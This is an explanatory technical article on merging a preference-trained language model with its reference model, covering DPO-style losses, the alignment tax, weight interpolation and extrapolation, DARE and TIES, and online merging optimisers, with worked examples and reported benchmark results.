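# Merging a language model with its reference model to regularise preference training

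## What does it mean to merge a policy with its reference model?

Merging a policy with its reference model means averaging the weights of a language model in training (the policy) with those of an earlier copy of it (the reference model). Developers do this in preference training, the stage at which a language model learns to favour the answers that people prefer. This training tends to damage abilities the model already had. The usual safeguard is a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. Merging instead acts directly on the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Much of the founding work dates from 2023 and 2024, and current methods differ mainly in what they average and when.

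### Preference training and the reference model

A language model starts as a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing text. Good examples take a lot of work to write, and people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. Preference training therefore uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

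The policy has weights θ, and the reference model has weights θ_ref, which stay frozen in the standard method. The reference model is usually the SFT model. The policy starts from the same model, so the two are identical before the first training step.

In the older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the pairs. This is a network that gives each answer a score, r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. They then train the policy to

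maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for it, and E is an average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's: it is the average, over answers the policy writes, of log(π_θ/π_ref), and it is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and a policy free of any penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

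Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), aims at the same optimum with neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the known solution of the objective above:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, but nobody can compute it in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z(x). They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel.

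Write h_c for log(π_θ/π_ref) on the chosen answer and h_r for the same log-ratio on the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair is then

L = −log σ(β(h_c − h_r))

and its gradient is

∇L = −β · σ(−β(h_c − h_r)) · [∇log π_θ(y_c|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_r|x)]

A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1 that is largest when the policy has the pair in the wrong order. The reference model appears only in that weight, so for a single pair it affects the size of the update but not its direction.

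Suppose β = 0.1, h_c = +2 and h_r = −3. The policy gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected answer about a twentieth. The gap between the log-ratios is 5 and the scaled margin is 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474 and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. At the start of training, with both log-ratios at zero, the loss was 0.693 and the weight 0.5. The pair has kept about three quarters of its starting weight even though the policy has moved considerably. With β = 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a weight of 0.076, about 15% of its starting value. A larger β therefore constrains the policy in DPO by making each pair's weight fall sooner as the policy moves away from the reference model.

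The loss doesn't fully tie the policy to its reference model. It depends only on the difference h_c − h_r, and Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of a course on preference training that the policy can widen this difference while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also shows that the regularisation in DPO and related methods applies to the answers in the dataset, and that it generally differs from the KL divergence in the original objective, which concerns the answers the policy would write.

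Two methods related to DPO recur in the merging experiments. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared loss to pull the gap h_c − h_r towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable and compares each answer's log-ratio with a baseline estimated from the policy's current KL divergence.

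A weakness in DPO motivated IPO. If one answer always beats another in the data, the Bradley–Terry model can only account for it with an infinite difference in reward, and no finite β keeps the policy close to the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy problem with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair. DPO put all the probability on the overall winner at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. Real preference data mostly record one verdict per pair, so near-certain preferences are normal. In the worked example above, IPO's target would be exactly 5, and the pair would not push the policy any further.

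### Over-optimisation and the alignment tax

Preference data are a proxy for what people want, and a policy can keep improving on that proxy after its answers have stopped getting better. Over-optimisation is the point at which further training makes the answers worse. Tang and colleagues produced it in a controlled experiment with several DPO-like losses. As they lengthened training or varied β, the policy's performance first rose and then fell. The losses produced similar curves, though their best values of β differed. One cause of over-optimisation is that policies learn shortcuts. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe policies that exploit features such as length and style, which happen to correlate with winning answers.

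The alignment tax is a different kind of loss, in which the model's answers may well please people more but the model gets worse at something else, such as mathematics or reading. Ethayarajh and colleagues give a small, clear example. They trained a supervised model, Zephyr-β-SFT, with DPO for one pass over UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 46.3 to 44.1. The same run raised its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 57.2 to 58.2, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.0 to 40.0. So the tax is uneven, and an average over benchmarks can hide it. It also depends on the loss function, since KTO on the same data raised the BIG-Bench Hard score to 52.6.

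The obvious remedy is a larger β, which works but involves a trade-off. When Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, varied β in DPO, higher values improved the average benchmark score but lowered the scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which measure how much a judge likes the model's answers. Lower values weakened the model's basic abilities. Merging is an attractive second control because it acts directly on the weights, and so does not depend on which prompts and answers are in the preference data.

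### Averaging two networks

Weight interpolation is a weighted average of two models' parameters, taken one parameter at a time:

θ_merged = (1 − γ)θ + γθ_ref

The pull weight γ is the share that comes from the reference model. If a parameter is 0.5000 in the reference and 0.5020 in the policy, merging with γ = 0.25 sets it to 0.5015.

Merging papers often work with delta parameters, also called a task vector, which are the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from. In these terms, the formula above becomes θ_merged = θ_ref + (1 − γ)(θ − θ_ref). Merging the policy with its reference therefore keeps the direction of the change preference training made to the weights and multiplies its size by 1 − γ. The starting point differs between papers, though. Lu and colleagues measure both models' delta parameters from the pre-trained model, so the reference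 has its own delta (what SFT changed) and the policy's delta holds the changes from both SFT and preference training.

It is not obvious that averaging two networks' weights should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The network halfway between two good ones may be useless. Researchers call the rise in loss along the straight line between two networks a barrier, and two networks are linearly mode connected when there is little or no barrier between them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define this as the condition that the loss at every point on the line must not exceed the loss of the worse endpoint by more than a small tolerance. This rules out a useless merge of two good networks, but a merged model could meet the condition and still be no better than the worse endpoint.

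The standard test comes from Frankle and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They copied a network, trained the two copies with the data in different random orders, and measured the error along the straight line between the trained weights. Making the copies at different points in training shows when a run settles into one low-loss region, or basin. For standard vision models this happens early in training, a finding that *Model Merging* (2026) restates as part of the field's foundations.

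Fine-tuning begins long after that point. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned image classifiers from the same pre-trained weights in separate runs and generally found no barrier between them. A shared starting point helps for two reasons. It keeps the hidden units in the same order, so that the parameter in a given position does the same job in both networks. It also keeps the networks near each other, and Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why distance matters:

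loss(average) − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖²

Here L limits how sharply the loss can curve. The bound grows with the square of the distance between the two models being merged. Two training runs that each move a distance d from a common start, in unrelated directions, end up about 1.4d apart. A policy that has moved d from its reference is only d away from it, so the bound for merging those two is half as large.

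Averaging fails badly when the networks did not start training from the same weights. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. A single layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and two independent training runs are unlikely to arrive at the same one. For example, if one unit responds to questions and another responds to code, and their positions are swapped in the second network, averaging produces two identical units that each respond weakly to both.

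A shared starting point is not a guarantee either. For language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained model can land in a few separate basins, which seem to correspond to different ways of solving the task. A search for a reordering of units that would remove the barriers between these basins found none. The models can also move too far apart. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that SFT usually changes a parameter by less than 0.002, whereas continued pre-training soon produces changes of around 0.03. If every parameter moved fifteen times as far, the bound above would loosen 225-fold. Preference training is normally short and uses small steps, so its changes should fall at the small, safe end of this range, but a long or aggressive run could exceed it.

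### Two rules for merging deltas

Plain averaging treats every parameter alike. Two refinements from 2023, both designed for combining models fine-tuned on different tasks, drop some of the delta parameters before merging.

DARE ("drop and rescale"), from Yu and colleagues, sets each delta parameter to zero at random with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which leaves the expected value of each one unchanged. It then scales the resulting deltas from all the models and adds them to the weights of the model they started from.

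*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIES ("trim, elect sign and merge"), which keeps only the largest delta parameters of each model, typically the top 20%. For each position, it then picks the sign with the greater total magnitude, averages the remaining values that have that sign, and adds the scaled average to the starting weight.

Suppose that at one position the policy's delta is +0.003 and the reference's is −0.001. A plain average gives +0.001. TIES discards the reference's value and gives +0.003, assuming both survive the trimming and the scale is 1. DARE with p = 0.9 turns the policy's delta into either 0 or +0.03, and the reference's into either 0 or −0.01. This crude procedure works because fine-tuning deltas are highly redundant. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of them, and 99% in the largest models, with little effect on the abilities they tested. The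 rescaling is essential, since dropping even 30 or 40% without it did visible harm. Sign conflicts are also common enough to matter, and Yadav and colleagues found them even between two models, the number involved in merging a policy with its reference.

### Where a merge can enter

The merge described so far, known as offline merging, is a single operation on two finished models. The online merging optimisers of Lu and colleagues instead blend the reference's delta parameters into each training update. Other methods update the reference model, either by averaging the policy into it (a soft update) or by replacing it with the policy (a hard update). In both cases, the refresh weight α gives the policy's share. A geometric mixture keeps both models' weights unchanged and averages their log-probabilities.

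| Where the merge enters | What it averages | When |
|---|---|---|
| The finished weights | The policy's weights and the reference's, or their delta parameters, with share γ for the reference | Once, after training has ended |
| Each update | The optimiser's proposed change to the policy and the reference's delta parameters, with share γ for the latter | At every training step |
| The reference model | The reference's weights and the policy's, with share α for the policy (α = 1 is a hard update) | At each refresh, during a run or between rounds |
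| The output probabilities | The log-probabilities of the two models, renormalised to sum to one | Whenever the method computes probabilities, in training or while generating text |

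## Does averaging the trained model with its reference afterwards repair the damage?

The simplest way to merge is to finish preference training as usual and then average the trained weights with the reference weights once. A pull weight of γ = 0 gives the trained policy, and γ = 1 gives the reference model. Values in between lie on a straight line through weight space, and a developer can test any number of them without further training. Plotting each merged model's preference score against its score on other abilities gives a curve that joins the two original models. If both scores changed in proportion to γ, the curve would be straight, and merging would trade one score for the other at a fixed rate. Averaging is worthwhile when the curve bows outwards, so that a small pull towards the reference recovers much of the lost ability and lowers the preference score only slightly.

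How much the curve bows depends partly on how far training went. In a simple model, the damage to other abilities grows as t², where t = 1 − γ is the fraction of the weight change that the merge keeps, and the preference score is a parabola in t. If the parabola peaks at the trained policy (t = 1), a merge with γ = 0.2 keeps 96% of the preference gain and removes 36% of the damage. If it peaks at t = 2, the same merge removes as much damage but keeps only 85% of the gain. Real curves need not be parabolas, but the slope at the trained policy matters in the same way, because a small step back towards the reference lowers the preference score very little unless the score was still rising when training stopped.

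### The case for averaging

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the original case for averaging. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations and then trained it on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that one. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first, then declined.

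Averaging was compared with early stopping, with penalties on the distance between θ and θ_ref, and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which confines the weight change to a few small matrices. It was also compared with distillation, which penalises differences between the two models' outputs. All of these methods reduced the damage but lowered the reward somewhat, and averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly every alternative. It also beat replaying pre-training data on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed sample was four times the size of the preference data. Such a sample is still only about 0.01% of the pre-training corpus.

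Their explanation is about features, the properties of the input that a network relies on. Suppose two models for similar tasks each use n features, of which n_o are shared, and every feature fails with some probability. The averaged model uses both sets, so enough of them are less likely to fail together. In their simplified model, accuracy depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which averaging multiplies by √(2n/(n + n_o)). This factor is 1 if the two models use the same features and about 1.4 if they share none. Averaging has no such benefit when the tasks are unrelated.

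The theory was built for classifiers, but it also predicts that averaging a language model with its reference should help most in the lower layers. These layers supply the good representations of words that the model needs both to answer questions well and to please people, though the two tasks differ. Lin and colleagues averaged only layers 1 to 8 of the model's 26, and both the reward and the benchmark scores went up. They saw the same pattern after DPO and after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This is better evidence for the theory than the overall trade-off, because merely undoing part of the training would not be expected to raise the reward.

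They turned the finding into a method, heterogeneous model averaging, which splits the network into three blocks and gives each its own γ. The method fixes the mean of the three values and searches for the combination with the highest reward. Using six or nine blocks gave slightly worse results, probably because the search then overfits the reward. For general use they recommend γ = 0.8, which keeps a fifth of the change that preference training made. With a mean γ of 0.8, the method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO, from 8.10% to 9.32%. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's own. Zephyr's reading comprehension score also rose, from 37.5 to 38.9.

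### A weaker result on newer models

Lu and colleagues tested one-off merging as a baseline for their method, which merges at every training step. They trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback and merged each with its reference by plain averaging, DARE and TIES. The table compares the merged models with ordinary DPO using AdamW, the standard optimiser. The DPO column gives the change from the reference model.

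| Model | Score | Change due to DPO | Then linear merge | Then DARE | Then TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Benchmark average | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | AlpacaEval 2 | +0.80 | −0.96 | −0.72 | −0.41 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Benchmark average | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | +0.95 | −1.65 | −1.59 | −1.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | Benchmark average | +0.3 | −1.2 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
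| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | +1.18 | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.21 |

In motivating their method, Lu and colleagues write that offline merging repairs the alignment tax but lowers preference scores. Their results support this only weakly. Linear merging raised the benchmark average on one of the three models, by 0.2 points, and lowered it on the other two. More than half of the drop on Llama-3-8B came from one category, code-switching, which concerns answers that slip into another language.

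DPO left the benchmark average unchanged on the smallest model and raised it on the other two, so there was no average loss for merging to repair. Some categories did get worse, and merging repaired them with mixed success. On Qwen1.5-1.8B, DPO lowered the agent-task score by 3.3 points, and linear merging recovered 3.0 of them. On Qwen1.5-7B, DPO lowered the code-switching score by 3.3 points, and linear merging recovered 0.8. DPO also lowered the smallest model's reading comprehension score by 1.4 points, and linear merging lowered it by another 0.3.

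Averaging does worse on the preference scores. On both Qwen models, linear merging lost more on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO had gained, so the merged model scored below both the trained model and its reference. The differences are small, so this could be noise, or it could be a slight barrier between the two sets of weights. Either way, these curves do not bow outwards. The results probably differ from those of Lin and colleagues in large part because training did obvious damage in their experiments and very little in these.

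### Later uses and tests

One-off averaging has nevertheless become a routine step in building models. It is also a stage of WARP, a 2024 reinforcement learning method that interpolates towards the starting weights. A more recent example is *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the telecoms company Orange adapted Qwen3 models to Wolof, a language spoken mostly in Senegal. They ran SFT on mostly Wolof data, then DPO to restore general assistant behaviour. The DPO data consisted of about 234,000 preference pairs, 98% of them in English and none in Wolof.

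They tried merging at two points. After SFT, the best mixture was 0.4 of the original model and 0.6 of the adapted one. After DPO, it was one third each of the original, SFT and DPO models. In terms of weight changes, the three-way average is

θ_merged = θ_original + ⅔(change from SFT) + ⅓(change from DPO)

so it undoes a third of the language training and two thirds of the preference training. Relative to the SFT model, the preference step has γ = 2/3, not far from the strong pull that Lin and colleagues recommend.

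Most of the gains came from SFT. The effects of DPO and merging varied with model size, perhaps because Lecorvé and colleagues tuned the settings only at 8 billion parameters. The released models, which use the best recipe found at each size, still show damage. On a scale where 0 is chance, scores for function calling (deciding when and how to use an external tool) fell from 0.67 to 0.46 in the 8B model and from 0.70 to 0.35 in the 14B model, mainly because the models call tools when none is needed.

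In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare averaging directly with other safeguards, using reward models rather than policies. They trained an 8B Llama model on preference labels from a 1B model, then tested it on the same dataset and on two unfamiliar ones. Their own method, ANCHOR, penalises the network during training when its internal activations move away from those of a frozen copy. The numbers below are accuracy gains over the 1B model, in percentage points, after training on the HelpSteer3 dataset.

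| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Weight interpolation after training | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on weight distance (L2-SP) | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Averaging the trained model with its reference improved results on the unfamiliar datasets and slightly worsened them on the familiar one, as is usual. But the weight-distance penalty did better than averaging on all three datasets, and early stopping did better on two. Lin and colleagues had found averaging better than both. The comparison covers one model family and one training dataset, so it does not overturn their ranking, but it suggests that the ranking depends on the task and that acting on the weights during training works better than correcting them afterwards.

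### Going past the trained model

In the interpolation formula, (1 − γ)θ + γθ_ref, γ can also be negative. With γ = −0.5, the formula becomes θ + 0.5(θ − θ_ref), which moves the parameters past the trained policy by half the distance that training moved them from the reference. A parameter of 0.5000 in the reference and 0.5020 in the policy ends up at 0.5030. In the toy model with its peak at t = 2, this multiplies the preference gain by 1.25 and the damage by 2.25.

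Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, call this ExPO. They applied it to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, trying values of γ from −0.1 to −0.5 and keeping the one that scored best with a separate reward model. All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2, by 0.3 to 4.5 points after correcting for the judge's bias towards long answers. All twelve also improved on MT-Bench, though some by very little. The average over six ability benchmarks rose slightly overall, so the extra distance did not cause the extra damage the toy model would predict.

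The argument for why this works is a first-order approximation. For a small step a = −γ along the direction Δ = θ − θ_ref, the preference score S changes by

S(θ + aΔ) − S(θ) ≈ a · ∇S(θ) · Δ

If the score is still rising along Δ where training stopped, extrapolating slightly further raises it. Merging slightly back towards the reference should then lower the score at the same initial rate. When Zheng and colleagues interpolated between SFT models and their preference-trained versions, the merged models' rewards were usually between those of the two originals.

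The success of extrapolation therefore implies that many released models had not moved far enough from their reference to get the best scores from automated judges. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that ties the policy to the reference and to the noise in learning from sampled text. If they are right, the usual regularisation was too strong to maximise preference scores, and averaging such a model with its reference would lower its scores.

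More training is not a substitute, though. Zheng and colleagues trained one SFT model with DPO on different fractions of UltraFeedback, then extrapolated from each resulting model.

| Share of data | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

A model trained on 20% of the data and then extrapolated beat the model trained on all of it, even when the latter was extrapolated too. With 40% of the data, even a small extrapolation made the answers much longer without a matching gain in quality. This is probably because the model had begun to learn that preferred answers are longer (they average 319 tokens in this dataset, against 277 for rejected ones), and extrapolation amplifies everything in the weight change, including that preference for length. Raising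 the learning rate or repeating the data had a similar effect. A policy can therefore start learning unwanted features, such as length, before it has moved far enough from its reference.

Whether extrapolation helps also depends on the pair of models. Zheng and colleagues found that it made answers worse when applied to a pre-trained model and its SFT version, and gave no benefit for two separately trained models. With two SFT models built on different pre-trained models, the extrapolated model could collapse.

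Lin and colleagues improved Zephyr-7B-β on AlpacaEval 2 by moving it back towards its SFT model, while Zheng and colleagues improved the same model by moving it further away, from 10.2% to 11.1% before the length correction. The methods differed, as only Lin and colleagues varied the adjustment by layer. But either result could be chance, because AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and a win rate near 10% therefore has a standard error of about one point. The consistent results across twelve models are stronger evidence for extrapolation than this one comparison.

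Liu (2025), in *PEO*, combined the two directions. Liu trained one policy for helpfulness and another for harmlessness with DPO, averaged them, and then moved the average further along both sets of delta parameters. If the averaging weights sum to one, the whole procedure reduces to

θ_merged = θ_ref + c_1Δ_1 + c_2Δ_2

where c_1 + c_2 is 1 for a plain average and can exceed 1 with extrapolation. For Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval's prompts, a reward model scored the helpfulness of the SFT model at 0.54, the plain average at 2.83 and the extrapolated model at 12.06. The harmfulness score, where lower is better, went from −10.18 to −11.02 and −12.24.

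These gains look suspiciously large. The helpfulness policy alone reached only 3.70, so extrapolation more than tripled the gain from DPO. Over-optimising a learned reward can also produce a jump of that size. The improvement was much smaller on Mistral-7B, from 7.66 for the SFT model to 8.72, and on one set of prompts the extrapolated Llama-3-8B was more harmful than the plain average.

### Merging several preference-trained policies

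Averaging two policies with each other also moves the result towards their common reference, because their weight changes partly cancel where they differ. If the two changes are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their average is only 71% as long as either. Spherical interpolation avoids this shrinkage by rotating from one change to the other while keeping the length.

Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, trained versions of PLLuM-12B, a Polish language model, with DPO, KTO and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a loss that needs no reference model. They then averaged these versions in pairs, and a larger model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a human-written one. Plain averages mostly scored close to the midpoint of their parents' scores, and safety barely changed. The main exception was proactivity, where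 equal mixtures of DPO with KTO and of DPO with ORPO scored about 20 percentage points below the midpoint.

Spherical interpolation at first produced models that did not work. The normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, caused the failure, and the merges worked once Motyka and colleagues averaged those layers' parameters linearly. The proactivity of the DPO and ORPO mixture then rose to 4 points above the midpoint. That fits the idea that the plain average had lost something by shortening the weight change, although the test used only 181 prompts.

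Preference-trained models may be easier to merge than supervised ones because DPO changes the weights more selectively. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) analyse the part of the DPO gradient that sets its direction, which is the gradient for the chosen answer minus the gradient for the rejected one. The two answers often share words, especially at the beginning. Where they open identically, their gradients cancel, leaving only the parameters that distinguish the answers. In five models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters, they found that more than 90% of the entries of this difference were close to zero, compared with between 4% and 20% for the SFT gradient, which involves no subtraction. DPO also concentrates on a few difficult pairs, because the gradient weight shrinks once the policy ranks a pair correctly. In Llama-3-8B, after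 three passes over 1,000 pairs, a tenth of them accounted for 52% of the accumulated weight.

If two tasks change mostly different parameters, adding their changes should do little harm. Sasaki and Sato measured the overlap between the most active 1% of parameters for helpfulness and for harmlessness in GPT-2 Medium, and found 49% for SFT and 11% for DPO. A second measure, of how much one task's update disturbs the other, was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO across their tests. Part of that ratio may come from scale, since only the DPO gradients include the factor β.

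DPO also has an advantage over SFT in the merging experiment, though a smaller one. The delta parameters for the two tasks were added, with a scale chosen on validation data, and the result was compared with each single-task model. The DPO models lost 0.027 on helpfulness and 0.026 on harmlessness, from starting scores of about 0.65. The SFT models lost 0.110 and 0.102. With UltraFeedback as the second task, SFT's losses were two to three times as large as DPO's.

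This bears only indirectly on merging a policy with its reference. A plain average scales down a single weight change, so there is no second change to interfere with it. Overlap matters more for DARE and TIES, which treat the changes from SFT and preference training separately, and for three-way mixtures like the Wolof one. In those cases, a sparse DPO update should be easier to scale up or down without disturbing what the model learned from SFT. The advantage would be smaller for preference pairs whose two answers share little text, because their gradients would no longer cancel.

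## How does merging at every training step change the update?

Averaging the weights once, after training, rescales the finished weight change. Merging during training moves the policy before the next gradient is computed, so it can change the course of the run as well as its end point. The two main methods are to keep pulling the weights back towards the reference model and to mix part of an earlier weight change into each new step. These methods look similar when written down but behave quite differently.

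### A constant pull towards the reference

The simplest scheme repeats the weight average after every step. If u is the change that the optimiser proposes, the new weights are

θ ← (1 − γ)(θ + u) + γθ_ref

Subtracting θ_ref from both sides gives a rule for the displacement d = θ − θ_ref:

d ← (1 − γ)(d + u)

Each merge shrinks the policy's total displacement from its reference, d, by a fraction γ. If the optimiser's update u is the same at every step, the displacement grows until the shrinkage cancels the new update, which happens at d = (1 − γ)u/γ. With γ = 0.01, the displacement levels off at 99u and reaches 63% of that in the first 100 steps. Without merging, it would keep growing by u at every step and reach 1,000u after 1,000 steps.

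The rule also shrinks each past step's contribution as training continues. With γ = 0.01, that contribution halves every 69 steps, so the last batches of data affect the final policy more than the first ones do. A one-off merge scales the contributions of all steps equally.

Rearranging the update shows what the merge adds:

change in θ = (1 − γ)u − γ(θ − θ_ref)

The second term is weight decay, with the reference model as its target instead of zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) named the corresponding penalty L2-SP, for "starting point", in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. The penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the loss, so a gradient step with learning rate η includes the term −ηλ(θ − θ_ref), which equals the second term when γ = ηλ. The only difference is that merging also multiplies u by 1 − γ.

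Li and colleagues objected to ordinary weight decay in fine-tuning because it pulls the weights towards zero and away from pre-trained values worth keeping. In tests on image classifiers, they found that all the penalties centred on the pre-trained weights did better than ordinary decay, and they recommended L2-SP as the standard baseline.

There is also an exact correspondence. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, show that the merged weights are the unique x that minimises

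½‖x − (θ + u)‖² + (γ / 2(1 − γ)) · ‖x − θ_ref‖²

so each merge solves a small problem of its own, staying near the weights that the optimiser wanted while paying for distance from the reference.

In practice, merging can still differ from an L2-SP penalty. Adam, the optimiser used in most language model training, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. This division distorts the penalty's pull towards the reference model, but doesn't affect a merge, which happens afterwards. Most runs also reduce the learning rate to almost zero by the end, and the pull from L2-SP shrinks with it. A merge with a fixed γ still removes the same fraction of the displacement from the reference model at each step, even when the optimiser's updates are tiny. A hundred such steps at γ = 0.01 would undo 63% of the displacement, so γ should fall along with the learning rate.

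For DPO, the pull supplies something that the loss lacks. The weight on each pair in the DPO gradient never quite reaches zero. Take a toy policy with a single parameter d, where the gap h_c − h_r for the only pair equals d. DPO pushes d up for ever, though more and more slowly. With an L2-SP penalty, the policy stops where the two forces balance:

β · σ(−βd) = λd

For β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this gives d ≈ 4.0. IPO would also stop, at d = 5, but by changing the loss.

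### From the full merge to the online merging optimisers

Lu and colleagues also wanted to merge at every step, but they worked with delta parameters. Write θ_b for the pre-trained weights, τ = θ − θ_b for the policy's delta and τ_ref = θ_ref − θ_b for the reference model's, the SFT delta. Their starting point was a full merge:

θ ← θ_b + F(τ + u) ⊕ F(τ_ref)

Here F drops some entries, as DARE and TIES do, and ⊕ is the rule for combining the remaining ones. If F drops nothing and ⊕ is a weighted average, the full merge simplifies to (1 − γ)(θ + u) + γθ_ref, which is identical to the constant pull above.

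Lu and colleagues found the full merge unstable and hard to train with. It also requires a copy of the pre-trained weights in memory. They don't explain the instability, but the dropping step is a likely cause, because F acts on the policy's whole delta at every step. If F keeps half of the entries at random, an entry has about a one in a thousand chance of remaining after ten steps. The policy would lose most of what it learned from SFT almost at once without rescaling, and DARE's rescaling would make the few remaining entries 1,024 times too large. The values of γ that suit a one-off merge are also far too strong when merging at every step. At γ = 0.5, the repeated pull keeps the policy from moving further than one step's worth of movement from its reference.

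Their solution was to take τ out of the merge and combine only the new step with the SFT delta:

θ ← θ + F(u) ⊕ F(τ_ref)

They justify this relaxation by arguing that earlier updates have already merged the accumulated delta with the reference. The relaxation gives two optimisers, one for each merging rule.

OnDARE keeps each entry at random with probability q, the reserve rate, and adds the results:

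θ ← θ + (1 − γ)F(u) + γF(τ_ref)

OnTIES keeps the largest entries of u and of τ_ref, a proportion q of each, and weights them in the same way. It adds the two weighted values where their signs match and uses only the larger where their signs differ. Neither optimiser rescales the surviving entries, because Lu and colleagues found that rescaling made training over many steps numerically unstable.

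Here is an example with three parameters, γ = 0.5 and nothing dropped:

| | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser's step u | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| SFT delta τ_ref | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| OnDARE update | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| OnTIES update | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.025 |

For the second parameter, the weighted values are −0.10 and +0.125. OnDARE adds them to get 0.025, while OnTIES keeps only the larger. Both methods move the parameter up, although the preference step alone would have moved it down. For the third parameter, the weighted preference step is larger, so it sets the direction, and OnTIES discards the SFT delta.

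### Does the SFT delta steer the update?

Lu and colleagues say that mixing in the SFT delta steers each gradient towards higher reward in a direction that agrees with SFT. The example above shows that the rule can do this if γ is large, but there are two reasons to doubt that it happened in their experiments.

The first is that the relaxed rule has lost its anchor. With nothing dropped, the two rules change the weights as follows:

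full merge: (1 − γ)u − γ(θ − θ_ref)

relaxed merge: (1 − γ)u + γ(θ_ref − θ_b)

The full merge pulls the policy towards its reference by an amount that depends on the policy's current parameters and is zero when the policy equals the reference. The relaxed merge instead adds the same term at every step. Suppose a parameter was 0.4980 after pre-training, 0.5000 after SFT and 0.5020 in the current policy. With γ = 0.01, the full merge lowers it by 0.00002, towards the reference, while the relaxed merge raises it by 0.00002, further from the reference.

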